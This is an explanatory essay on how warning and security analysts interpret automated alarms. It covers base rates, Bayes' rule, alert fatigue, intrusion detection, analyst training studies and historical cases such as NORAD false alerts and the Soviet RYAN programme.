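# How warning analysts use automated alarms: base rates, alert fatigue and trust in security and intelligence work

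## What warning analysts do and what automated warnings add

Warning analysts watch for rare and damaging events that someone has usually tried to hide, such as a missile launch, an invasion, a break-in to a computer network, or a hostile aircraft among friendly ones. They collect signs that such an event is coming or has begun, judge how likely it is, and tell decision-makers early enough for them to act. States call this work warning intelligence. Companies, universities and public bodies do something similar through a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's computers and investigates suspicious activity.

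In all of these jobs, machines now raise many of the alarms, and some also rank them or write the first explanation of what they mean. An alarm, usually called an "alert" in network monitoring, is a machine's signal that something needs attention. How an analyst should interpret an alarm depends on how rare the event is, how the machine tends to go wrong, and how much time there is to check.

### The analyst's job

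*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) is one of the few descriptions of warning analysis by someone who made a career of it. Cynthia Grabo was a US government analyst from 1942 to 1980 and wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. In a shorter 1987 monograph, *Warning Intelligence*, she traces the specialism to the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, when small groups of officials began listing what a foreign state might do before going to war. North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 largely surprised US intelligence agencies. Within weeks, an interagency Watch Committee began meeting weekly, and it continued to do so for 25 years.

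The central distinction in warning analysis, between indicators and indications, comes from these lists. An indicator is an observable step that an adversary should or may take before the event, such as calling up reservists. An indication is information that the step is actually happening, such as a report that one district called up its reservists on Tuesday. For Grabo, almost anything could be an indication, including the absence of something, as long as it gave some insight into what the adversary would do next.

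Strategic warning concerns whether an attack is likely and comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures, sometimes weeks or months ahead. Tactical warning comes when the forces are already moving, typically from radar or other sensors, and goes to the commander who must meet them. The two can be hard to tell apart. Grabo asked which kind of warning it would have been if someone had warned of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia on the afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before the tanks crossed the border.

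Agencies staff watch offices around the clock to read incoming reports and alert the right people to anything abnormal. Grabo thought these offices were necessary but far from sufficient. In her experience, the best warning came from analysts who had followed a problem for months and could connect a new report with an old, doubtful fragment. The night duty officer knew the latest reports best but had probably never seen that fragment. New signs may also become less frequent in the last days before an attack, so someone reading only current reports may conclude that the danger is easing. Software that scores each day's reports in isolation has the same weakness, even if it processes them faster, because it doesn't connect them with earlier reports.

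The analyst produces a judgment of probability, which nobody can confirm until it is too late to matter, and must then convey it to policymakers. Grabo's axiom was that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. In her example, Korea in 1950, American forces detected Chinese troops around 26 October, and by 15 November an interagency committee had reached a judgment that she considered a substantial warning of major intervention. Nobody ordered a halt to the advance towards the Chinese border, and the Chinese offensive began on 26 November. A recent monograph from the US National Intelligence University (Proctor, 2024) also treats warning as communication intended to prompt and enable a response.

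### From sensor to decision-maker

A warning can fail at several points between the enemy's act and the leader's decision. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, sets out the strategist Thomas Mahnken's four-part chain, which runs from the enemy's action through collection and analysis to the decision-maker.

Missile-attack warning goes through that chain in minutes. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the American system to their fellow senators. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. Ground radars then track the missile, which provides an independent check because whatever causes a false reading in a heat sensor probably won't cause the same one in a radar. Most of the radar data go to the computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which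 sends its analysis to three other command posts. The satellites and one type of radar also send data directly to all four command posts.

When the data look threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts hold a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would add the President. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 more over detections that might have threatened North America. Four threat assessment conferences followed in 1979 and 1980, and nobody had convened an attack conference by the time of the report. These numbers reflect a threshold (the strength of evidence at which a system raises an alarm) that was deliberately set low. Hart and Goldwater noted that the satellites had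 to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat that people had to rule out.

The technology has since changed. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported the retirement of the last two Defense Support Program satellites, and Space Operations Command (2025) accepted new data-processing software for the satellites' ground stations in September 2025. There is also far more activity to monitor. Lieutenant General David Miller, the head of Space Operations Command, said the Space Force's missile warning unit had tracked thousands of launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years (Grim, 2025, *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*).

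### Detecting, ranking and writing

Automated warnings come from three kinds of system, whose errors reach the analyst in different forms. A detector, such as a radar or an intrusion-detection program, turns raw signals into alarms. A scoring system ranks existing cases, such as the alerts in a security operations center's queue or the countries in a conflict forecast. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes an assessment in sentences.

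When a detector fails, it either reports nothing or gives a false signal. A scoring system can fail by ranking a real attack 900th in a list when analysts read only the first 200. It also cannot rank an attack that no detector reported. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of these tools, notes that the quality of the systems that generate alerts limits the quality of the systems that filter and rank them.

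Written assessments are the newest of the three. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a language model investigates an alert by querying the logs repeatedly and tracing the attack backwards. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) estimates what a SOC would save by using language models for triage (the first sorting of alerts), analysis and documentation. Its main calculation assumes that analysts notice every wrong answer and redo the task by hand; it includes a separate term for undetected errors but sets it to zero. This assumption is generous, because an error may be one false clause in a fluent paragraph, and whether people catch such errors is an empirical question.

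### Four outcomes and two different rates

An alarm system can produce four outcomes: a hit (it raises the alarm for a real event), a false alarm (it raises the alarm when nothing is wrong), a miss (it stays quiet during a real event) or a correct silence (it stays quiet when nothing is wrong). Security organisations can rarely count all four, because they do not know what they missed. Weather forecasters can, and CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the results of tornado forecasts that John Finley published in 1884.

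| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Alarm** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **No alarm** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The base rate is the share of all cases, with or without an alarm, in which the event occurs (51 of 2,803, or 1.8%). The hit rate is the share of real events that set off the alarm (28 of 51, or 55%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off (72 of 2,752, or 2.6%). Precision is the share of alarms that are real (28 of 100, or 28%). So 72% of Finley's alarms were false, although his false-alarm rate was under 3%.

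The 2.6% and the 72% both count the same 72 false alarms, but the first is a share of all the quiet days and places and the second is a share of all the alarms. When the event is rare, quiet cases vastly outnumber alarms, so the two figures differ widely. Bayes' rule relates them. A manufacturer can truthfully advertise the 2.6% even though the person answering the alarms finds that 72% of them are false. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here either. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, and a critic pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast a tornado.

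Specialists mix these numbers up in print. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) surveyed 26 articles in American meteorological journals that used the two terms in its title, and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The survey was part of a correction that its authors published after making the same mistake. In security research, *From Hype to ROI* gives a "true-positive rate" for alerts of each severity. That phrase normally means the hit rate, but the paper defines it as the fraction of alerts that need an operator's attention, which is closer to precision. To compare two studies, a reader has to check the denominator of each rate rather than rely on its label.

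The share of alerts that are "real" also depends on what counts as real. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the SOC of an American supercomputing centre had logged over four years. Only 0.01% related to successful attacks. At least 27% recorded failed attempts, and 49% were what practitioners call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. *From Hype to ROI*, by contrast, assumes that about 21% of alerts need attention, some 2,000 times the share that Yang and colleagues tied to successful attacks. Much of that gap exists because the two count different things. One event can also produce many alerts. In a break-in in November 2021, a single compromised server set off 1,069 alerts of one type.

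Strategic warning fits the table worst. Grabo pointed out that when Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the first months of the Second World War, warnings that had been valid when issued came to look false. A warning that leads a government to deter an attack also looks false. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting such cases into success and failure at all. The number of correct silences also depends on whether one counts quiet days, quiet weeks or quiet borders, so any false-alarm rate for strategic warning rests on an arbitrary choice of unit. The four outcomes are still useful here for thinking about errors.

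### How people respond to alarms

Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means staying at ease when it doesn't. An operator can show one without the other, for example by dismissing most alarms but never looking for trouble while the system is quiet.

Automation bias is relying on a system's output, or on the absence of an alarm, when available evidence shows that the system is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a system's advice when following it would have given better results. Researchers can't identify either from a single decision, because an analyst who overrules a system may have good reason to. They need to know what evidence the analyst had and how well the system would have performed.

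Alert fatigue is a decline in the attention or care that people give to alarms after long exposure to many of them, most false or unimportant. The 2026 survey of alert screening attributes it to a conflict between detection rules designed to miss nothing and teams that can read only a limited number of alerts. The cry-wolf effect is narrower, covering only slower or weaker responses caused by earlier false alarms. An analyst may therefore develop alert fatigue even if every alert is genuine but trivial.

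### Four settings compared

The research on these responses comes from very different workplaces. The missile figures below are from Hart and Goldwater, and the network figures are from Yang and colleagues, *From Hype to ROI* and *SherAgent*. The entries for strategic warning and air defence are rough descriptions.

| | Missile-attack warning | Strategic warning | Network monitoring | Air defence and target identification |
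|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real events** | No nuclear attack on North America; regional launches common | A handful of major crises a decade | 11 known successful attacks in four years at one centre; constant failed attempts | Very rare in peacetime, frequent in war |
| **Volume of alarms** | 78 conferences over possible threats in 1979 | Few formal alarms, floods of reports in a crisis | About 100 a day at the median organisation; 24,000–134,000 unfiltered at one centre | A few tracks to a crowded sky |
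| **Time to decide** | Minutes; an intercontinental missile flies for about 30 | Days to months | 10–20 minutes of work per serious alert | Seconds to minutes |
| **Feedback** | Within the hour | Months, years or never | Same day for 66% of known attacks; some may never surface | Usually soon after firing |
| **Cost of a miss** | Loss of forces and command posts before any response | Unprepared troops and leaders | Stolen data, damaged systems | Loss of the ship, base or city under attack |
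| **Cost of a false alarm** | Bombers on alert; at worst, retaliation for nothing | Costly mobilisation, lost credibility, possibly a provoked war | Analysts' time, many times a day | Death of friendly crews or civilian passengers |

Differences in base rate alone can change how well people perform. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier work by Dutt and colleagues, who trained people to judge simulated network alarms. Real threats made up 52% of the training cases for some participants and 12% for others. Everyone then judged a set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained on the 52% set caught more of the threats and raised fewer false alarms. Even 12% is far higher than the rate at the supercomputing centre, where one alert in 10,000 had to do with a successful attack, so this laboratory result may well overstate how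 people perform at work.

Feedback differs just as much. A SOC analyst closes many alerts a week and can learn which rules to distrust. A strategic analyst may see only a handful of true cases in a career, and learns mostly from failures. CIA's *Strategic Warning*, a paper on the agency's own analysis, acknowledges that this is because nobody keeps a record of successful warnings. Analysts can follow the advice to adjust their trust to a system's record only if that record exists. Following the advice to check a second source takes time, which the network analyst generally has and the air-defence crew may not.

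Results may not generalize even within one setting. Yang and colleagues studied a nine-person team guarding an unusually open research network, and say they do not expect its numbers to hold for every SOC. Missile-warning crews now see real launches constantly, but these are tests, space launches and regional strikes. For an attack on North America, they have only exercises and false alarms to learn from.

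## Working out what an alarm is worth from the base rate

Bayes' rule explains how most of Finley's tornado alarms could be false even though his false-alarm rate was so low. Before anyone investigates an alarm, an analyst can use the rule to calculate the chance that it is real from the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the cases where something is true with the cases where it isn't. A probability of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999, and a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Suppose a system watches many periods, a few of which contain an event. The number of real alarms is the number of periods with an event times the hit rate. The number of false alarms is the number of quiet periods times the false-alarm rate. Dividing real alarms by false alarms gives the rule:

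> odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the alarm sounds when there is an event than when there isn't. Finley's was about 21 (55% divided by 2.6%). The odds of a tornado before any forecast were about 1 to 54. Multiplying them by 21 gives odds of about 21 to 54 after an alarm, which matches the 28 hits and 72 false alarms in his record.

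Now take a rarer event and a much better system. The event occurs in 1 of 10,000 periods, the hit rate is 99% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. Over a million periods the results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Event** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| **No event** | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. The odds form gives the same answer, because odds of 1 to 9,999 multiplied by 99 are 1 to 101. The alarm is still informative because it makes the event about a hundred times more likely. Whether a 1% chance justifies action depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

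Improving this system's hit rate would hardly help, because even with a perfect hit rate only about 1% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives the same condition for systems that flag suspicious people, and uses it to explain why a DNA match can be strong evidence when a flag from mass screening is not. The difference depends on how many innocent people one should expect to flag, which is the number of people searched times the false-alarm rate. That number is typically far below one in DNA forensics but far above one in mass screening, where the few real targets are lost among the innocent people flagged.

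### Adding a second alarm

If a second, independent system of the same quality also raises an alarm, the analyst multiplies the odds by 99 again. Odds of 1 to 101 become 99 to 101, a probability of about 50%. A third independent alarm would raise the probability to 99%. If the second system raises no alarm, the odds return to the original 1 to 9,999.

Two systems are "independent" here if a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely in a quiet period, and a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely during an event. Their alarms still tend to occur together, because both should react to a real event. Two programs that read the same corrupted data feed are not independent. When one cause always sets off both, the second alarm is certain to follow the first, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no further evidence.

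Most real pairs of systems fall between full independence and complete overlap in their false alarms, and even a little overlap from shared causes makes their agreement much weaker evidence of a real threat. In the example, an independent second system would repeat 100 of the 9,999 false alarms by coincidence. The next table adds false alarms that both systems raise for the same reason.

| Share of the first system's false alarms that have a cause which also sets off the second | Chance that the event is real after both alarms |
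|---|---:|
| None | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| All | 1% |

If a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause, most of the benefit of the second system is lost. This is why missile-warning crews want a radar track as well as a heat signal. People often fail to notice when their sources overlap, but the number of systems that agree means almost nothing until someone has asked what could make them all wrong at once.

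### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this arithmetic to programs that detect computer break-ins. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write about a million audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. A single security officer with other duties would answer the alarms, and Axelsson supposed that this person could tolerate about half of them being false.

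On these assumptions, a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. Raising the false-alarm rate reduces that share far more. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms daily. One person might just get through them, but at most 2 of the 102 alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. He concluded that a detector is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, rather than by how well it recognises intrusions.

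He then compared this requirement with published test results. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that match known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but he left open whether they would do as well in the field, partly because the largest test used simulated traffic.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about how many false alarms the officer will tolerate. Axelsson had no experiments on how people respond to intrusion alarms, so he relied on studies of control rooms in power stations and mills. He also called his base rates subjective. These problems affect the claim that a particular detector is useless, but not the formula itself.

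### Whether the limit still binds

Axelsson expected logs to grow faster than attacks, which now looks wrong. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, failed attempts alone set off roughly 20,000 alerts a day. But defenders seldom want an alert for every failed attempt. The centre had a known successful attack only about once every four or five months, so an analyst who wants alarms only for break-ins faces a far lower base rate than Axelsson assumed.

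Recent detectors run into the same problem when they have to judge all the traffic. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) tests detectors of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. On one dataset, with a detector tuned to flag no more than 1% of harmless connections, precision was 14% when one connection in 1,000 belonged to an attack. At 340 decisions a second, that meant about 7,400 false alerts an hour. Lowering the limit to 0.1% cut the number to 313 an hour while missing about one attack connection in 900, and by the same arithmetic it would raise precision to about 80%. On a second dataset, the stricter limit still left 1,512 alerts an hour. The choice of limit mattered far more than the choice of model, as Axelsson would have predicted.

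*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent, built on a language model, that searches for malicious activity that existing alerts have missed. Customers graded 1,088 of its alerts over 120 days and judged 80.1% of them correct. However, the agent investigates only incidents that other software has already ranked as important. The paper gives no base rate for these incidents, but if, for illustration, one in five hides further malicious activity, a likelihood ratio of 16 is enough for 80% precision. At Axelsson's base rate, the same precision would take a likelihood ratio of about 200,000. The agent may be very good, but its precision comes partly from this earlier ranking, and it misses any attack in an incident that the ranking passed over.

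Much modern alert handling works this way. A quick filter discards most of the harmless cases, so the next stage starts from a higher base rate and can spend more time and resources on each case. Even so, many of the alerts that reach people are false. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors companies' AI agents, in which two automated tiers pass suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% of those alerts to be real threats and 49% to be false. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers.

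Designers can also raise the base rate by running a check only when attacks are more likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence against impersonation that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack, and 8.3% if one in 1,000 is. Running the check only at high-value moments, such as a large transfer, moves precision towards the higher figure. Another approach is to combine several weak alarms, because independent alarms are stronger evidence together than alone. Roelofs (2024) reports that a model combining alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees detected all 592 attacks in its evaluation with only 2 false positives. That is far better than any result Axelsson found, though the evaluation would not have counted a missed attack if nobody had labelled it.

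Test results can understate the problem of low base rates. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets in which real attacks caused between 1% and 98% of the alerts. They left out another dataset, with only 2 attack alerts in about 130,000, because its results would have been unstable. The exclusion was statistically reasonable, but that dataset was the closest to the conditions that make alarms hard to use. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) also cautions against applying benchmark rates to real deployments.

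So the limit still applies to unfiltered data, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists it as a main cause of alert fatigue today. However, methods for avoiding a verdict on every record have improved.

### How people misjudge alarms

Few people do this calculation correctly in their heads. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) recounts the best-known example. About 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of the cancers and gives a false positive for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result therefore has just under an 8% chance of having cancer. When David Eddy put the problem to 100 physicians, 95 gave answers roughly ten times too high.

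Psychologists usually attribute such answers to base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common the condition is. Another explanation is that people confuse the hit rate, how often the test detects a cancer that is present, with the precision, how often a positive test means cancer. Gaëlle Villejoubert and David Mandel separated the two explanations by setting the base rate at 50% in every problem, so that ignoring it would not cause errors. Most participants still broke Bayes' rule, and their errors followed the pattern that the confusion would produce. An analyst who reads "99% hit rate" as "99% likely to be real" therefore needs more training than a reminder that attacks are rare.

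People do better with natural frequencies, whole-number counts that keep the original group in view, than with probabilities. In this form, the mammogram problem reads "Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer; 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990." Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, and the counts already include the base rate. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite a meta-analysis that estimated about 4% correct answers with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, switching to natural frequencies raised medical students from 7% to 45% correct, averaged over four problems. The gain was about 30 percentage points on the problems with two or three test results, which resemble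 an analyst's task of weighing several alarms.

Training can improve performance further. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists solved the mammogram problem from probabilities, and 87% could solve such problems after learning to convert them into natural frequencies. Mandel describes experiments in which people who had learned to draw frequency trees did as well five weeks or three months later as they had right after training, while people who had learned the formula got worse. Still, most people in the meta-analysis failed even with natural frequencies. Fenwick and colleagues also point out that training improves performance with ordinary probabilities, so natural frequencies help beginners but are not the only way to reason well.

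### Tests on intelligence analysts

Mandel gave 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School of Military Intelligence a short lesson in frequency trees, with eight problems before it and eight matched problems after. In each problem, they estimated the probability that a person belonged to group A and then the probability that the same person belonged to group B. The two estimates should have added up to 100%, and their average total was 91% before the lesson and 99% after it. The share of trainees who always chose the group they had rated more likely rose from 53% to 83%.

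This is encouraging, but there was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Every problem also had a 50% base rate. The trainees learned to be consistent, but they were never tested on a rare event, so the experiment could not show whether the lesson cures base-rate neglect.

A later experiment did use unequal base rates. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, asked 50 British analysts which of four fictional tribes a detainee belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population, and the analysts also received 12 clues, such as the detainee's age group and language, with each clue's frequency in every tribe. Half of the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a standard intelligence technique in which the analyst fills in a table comparing each piece of evidence with each hypothesis,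 then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. ACH has no step for base rates, and Dhami (2019) notes that it gives no guidance on revising prior beliefs and may therefore be prone to base-rate neglect.

The four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They averaged 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. The average error per probability was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points.

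The paper's Bayesian calculation, which treats the clues as independent, gives the right answers as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. An analyst who ignored all 12 clues and simply gave the four base rates would have been off by about 10 points on average, less than half the analysts' error. The clues in this task largely cancelled out, which makes the base rates look more accurate than they otherwise would. The analysts' error could also have come from ignoring the base rates or from misreading the clues. Still, the comparison suggests that an analyst should write down the base rate first, then ask how far the evidence justifies moving away from it.

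Mandel and colleagues were able to correct much of the error afterwards. They adjusted each analyst's four numbers by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%, so that 20, 30, 40 and 30 became 15, 25, 35 and 25. This alone reduced the error by 35%, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging the answers of just two or three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging. Part of that benefit was statistical, because averaging random numbers also reduced their error, but only the analysts' averages came closer to the correct ranking of the tribes.

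### Estimating the rate of a rare event

Researchers supplied the base rate in these experiments, but a warning analyst has to find one, usually by choosing a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to count. A narrower class can make the rate more relevant, but it leaves fewer cases to estimate the rate from, so the result may be mostly noise. Suppose that 20 of 4,000 past years of rivalry between neighbouring states included an invasion. The rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.8%. Suppose also that one state massed troops on the border in 8 of those years, and 2 of the 8 ended in invasion. The rate for those 8 years is 25%, but the interval runs from 3% to 65%.

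An analyst can start from either class, as long as they don't use the same evidence twice. The 25% already reflects the massed troops, so an analyst who starts from it can't multiply the odds again on account of the troops.

Conflict datasets supply the counts for a base rate, but the rate depends on how each dataset defines conflict. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program records an armed conflict between organised parties, at least one of them a government, once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year. The Correlates of War project requires 1,000 battle deaths for a war. A rate from one will be far off for a question that uses the other's definition. Forecasting systems also estimate a current rate for each place. ViEWS, developed at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict, up to three years ahead, for countries and for smaller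 areas. Such forecasts are a better starting point than a global average, but they rely heavily on recent violence. They are weakest at predicting the first outbreak in a peaceful country, which is where warning analysts most need help.

An event that has never happened can still have a base rate above zero. Nobody has made a nuclear attack on North America in the 77 years since the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb. By a common rule of thumb, the rate of an event that has not occurred in *n* trials is probably below 3/*n*, because at any higher rate there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing one. Here that gives an upper limit of about 4% a year. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives 1 in 79, or 1.3%. The record is just as compatible with 0.1% or much less. Both methods also assume that the risk is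 the same every year, but it almost certainly varied during the Cold War.

A plausible range for the base rate can be enough, however. American missile-warning crews held 78 conferences over possible threats in 1979. Assuming that a real attack would certainly have led to a conference, the chance that any given one concerned a real attack was about 1 in 2,000 if the risk of attack was 4% a year, and 1 in 78,000 if the risk was 0.1%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 40, but on either one the duty officer should expect the alarm to be false and look for the fault. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* likewise recommends reporting the precision of commercial systems over a plausible range of base rates, because nobody knows the exact one.

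The range also has to change with events. Suppose that during a severe crisis the risk of attack reaches 1% in a single week, and conferences continue at the 1979 rate of 1.5 a week. The chance that any one conference concerns a real attack is then about 1 in 150. This chance is higher because the prior odds have risen, even though the sensors are no better. Those prior odds come from strategic analysts, whose warnings are useful even when they are too vague to act on, because the people watching the screens can use them to judge how seriously to take the next alarm.

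### Enemies who adapt

Unlike tornadoes, attackers study their targets. The objection to base rates in warning is that a capable enemy chooses a time and method that past frequencies make look unlikely, so the record misleads analysts exactly when it matters. Axelsson himself raised a version of this objection, arguing that vendors can't keep their products' detection patterns secret and that skilled intruders will vary their methods to avoid them. In the largest test he reviewed, hit rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors.

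The objection is right about some of the numbers in Bayes' rule. If the enemy learns to evade the system half the time in the example with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 99 to 50, and the chance that an alarm is real falls from 1% to 0.5%. An analyst would treat those two chances much the same way. Evasion does far more to weaken the reassurance that silence gives. A quiet system used to cut the odds of an attack by a factor of 99, and now it only halves them.

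An enemy can also deliberately raise the false-alarm rate. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and each one that ended peacefully made the next build-up look less alarming. Freitas and Gharib expect attackers to plant misleading traces for systems that use language models. An analyst who suspects this should give the indicator a lower likelihood ratio and look for another that is hard to fake.

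The analyst still needs a base rate. Someone who refuses to state one still acts as if the event had some probability, and the experiments on physicians and analysts give little reason to trust that unstated number. Past frequencies are more useful in some settings than others. In network monitoring, false alarms come mostly from ordinary users, who are numerous and not trying to deceive anyone, so last month's false-alarm rate is a fair guide to this month's. In strategic warning, there may be one opponent, a handful of comparable cases and a leader who can change his mind, so the base rate is only a starting point, with a wide range around it.

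## Choosing indicators and setting the alarm threshold

Before an analyst can update any odds, someone has to decide what to watch for. The best indicators are events that observers would see far more often before an attack than at other times. The likelihood ratio, applied here to a single indicator, measures how many times more often. Two invented examples show that an indicator can be informative in different ways.

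| | Seen before an attack | Seen in an ordinary month | Odds of attack if seen | Odds of attack if not seen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Leaders hold unscheduled meetings** | 95% | 20% | Multiply by about 5 | Divide by 16 |
| **Crews load nuclear weapons onto aircraft outside the alert force** | 30% | 0.1% | Multiply by 300 | Divide by 1.4 |

A good list includes some indicators that are reassuring when absent and others that are alarming when seen. Leaders almost always meet before a war, so a month without unusual meetings is reassuring. But they also meet over budgets and scandals, so seeing such meetings means little. Seeing crews load nuclear weapons is alarming, but they may work out of sight, so failing to see it proves almost nothing.

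An indicator must also appear early enough to be useful and be hard to fake. The order to launch is among the most diagnostic signs, but it comes too late. Political signs often come early, but Grabo considered them ambiguous because a state needs to take few political steps before attacking and can easily disguise those it takes. Most observers understood what the German-Soviet pact meant when it was announced about a week before the Second World War, but Japan avoided any political move that might have pointed to Pearl Harbor. Grabo gave more weight to a sudden military build-up beyond any defensive need, because states seldom disrupt their own forces that much during a crisis without expecting to use them.

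### The RYAN indicators

RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet intelligence programme to detect preparations for an American first strike. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recorded a KGB general's advice on it in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984). The general advised listing only the steps that a surprise attack would require. He explained that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might produce few of the signs on a long list. His advice is good for interpreting an absence of signs, but it doesn't help with false alarms, because a step can be necessary for an attack and also happen every week.

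The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) is far less selective. Its entries include a crowded White House car park, former presidents arriving in Washington, campaigns for blood donors and the mass slaughter of livestock. The full list eventually had 292 indicators. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, about 15 would appear every month even if nobody was planning an attack. They would also appear in clusters, because officials cancel leave, work on Sundays and fill car parks during any serious crisis, so twenty indicators with the same cause may be hardly better evidence than one.

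The catalogue also reflects what its authors already believed. Its entries include the closing of the largest museums, "maybe under the pretext of repair work", and troops kept at increased readiness under the pretext of an exercise. An analyst who followed these entries would count an innocent explanation, such as repairs or an exercise, as part of the threat. The catalogue has no section for evidence against an attack.

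Some of these expectations came from Soviet experience. Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941, and the Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes both as background to Soviet thinking. Soviet planners were likely to be suspicious of other countries' exercises because their own side had used exercises this way.

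### The computer and the officers

RYAN also had a computer model, which *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a White House advisory panel, describes from intelligence reporting. The model reportedly combined 40,000 weighted elements, based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It fixed the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45.

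This threshold applied to the wrong quantity. The score measured Soviet weakness, and the KGB assumed that enough weakness would tempt the United States to attack. A bad enough decade for the Soviet economy could therefore have pushed the score to the threshold even if nobody in Washington had considered a strike. More data or a faster computer would not have corrected that assumption. The Board found no evidence that Soviet leaders based contingency plans on the model, and could not tell how much it influenced their thinking.

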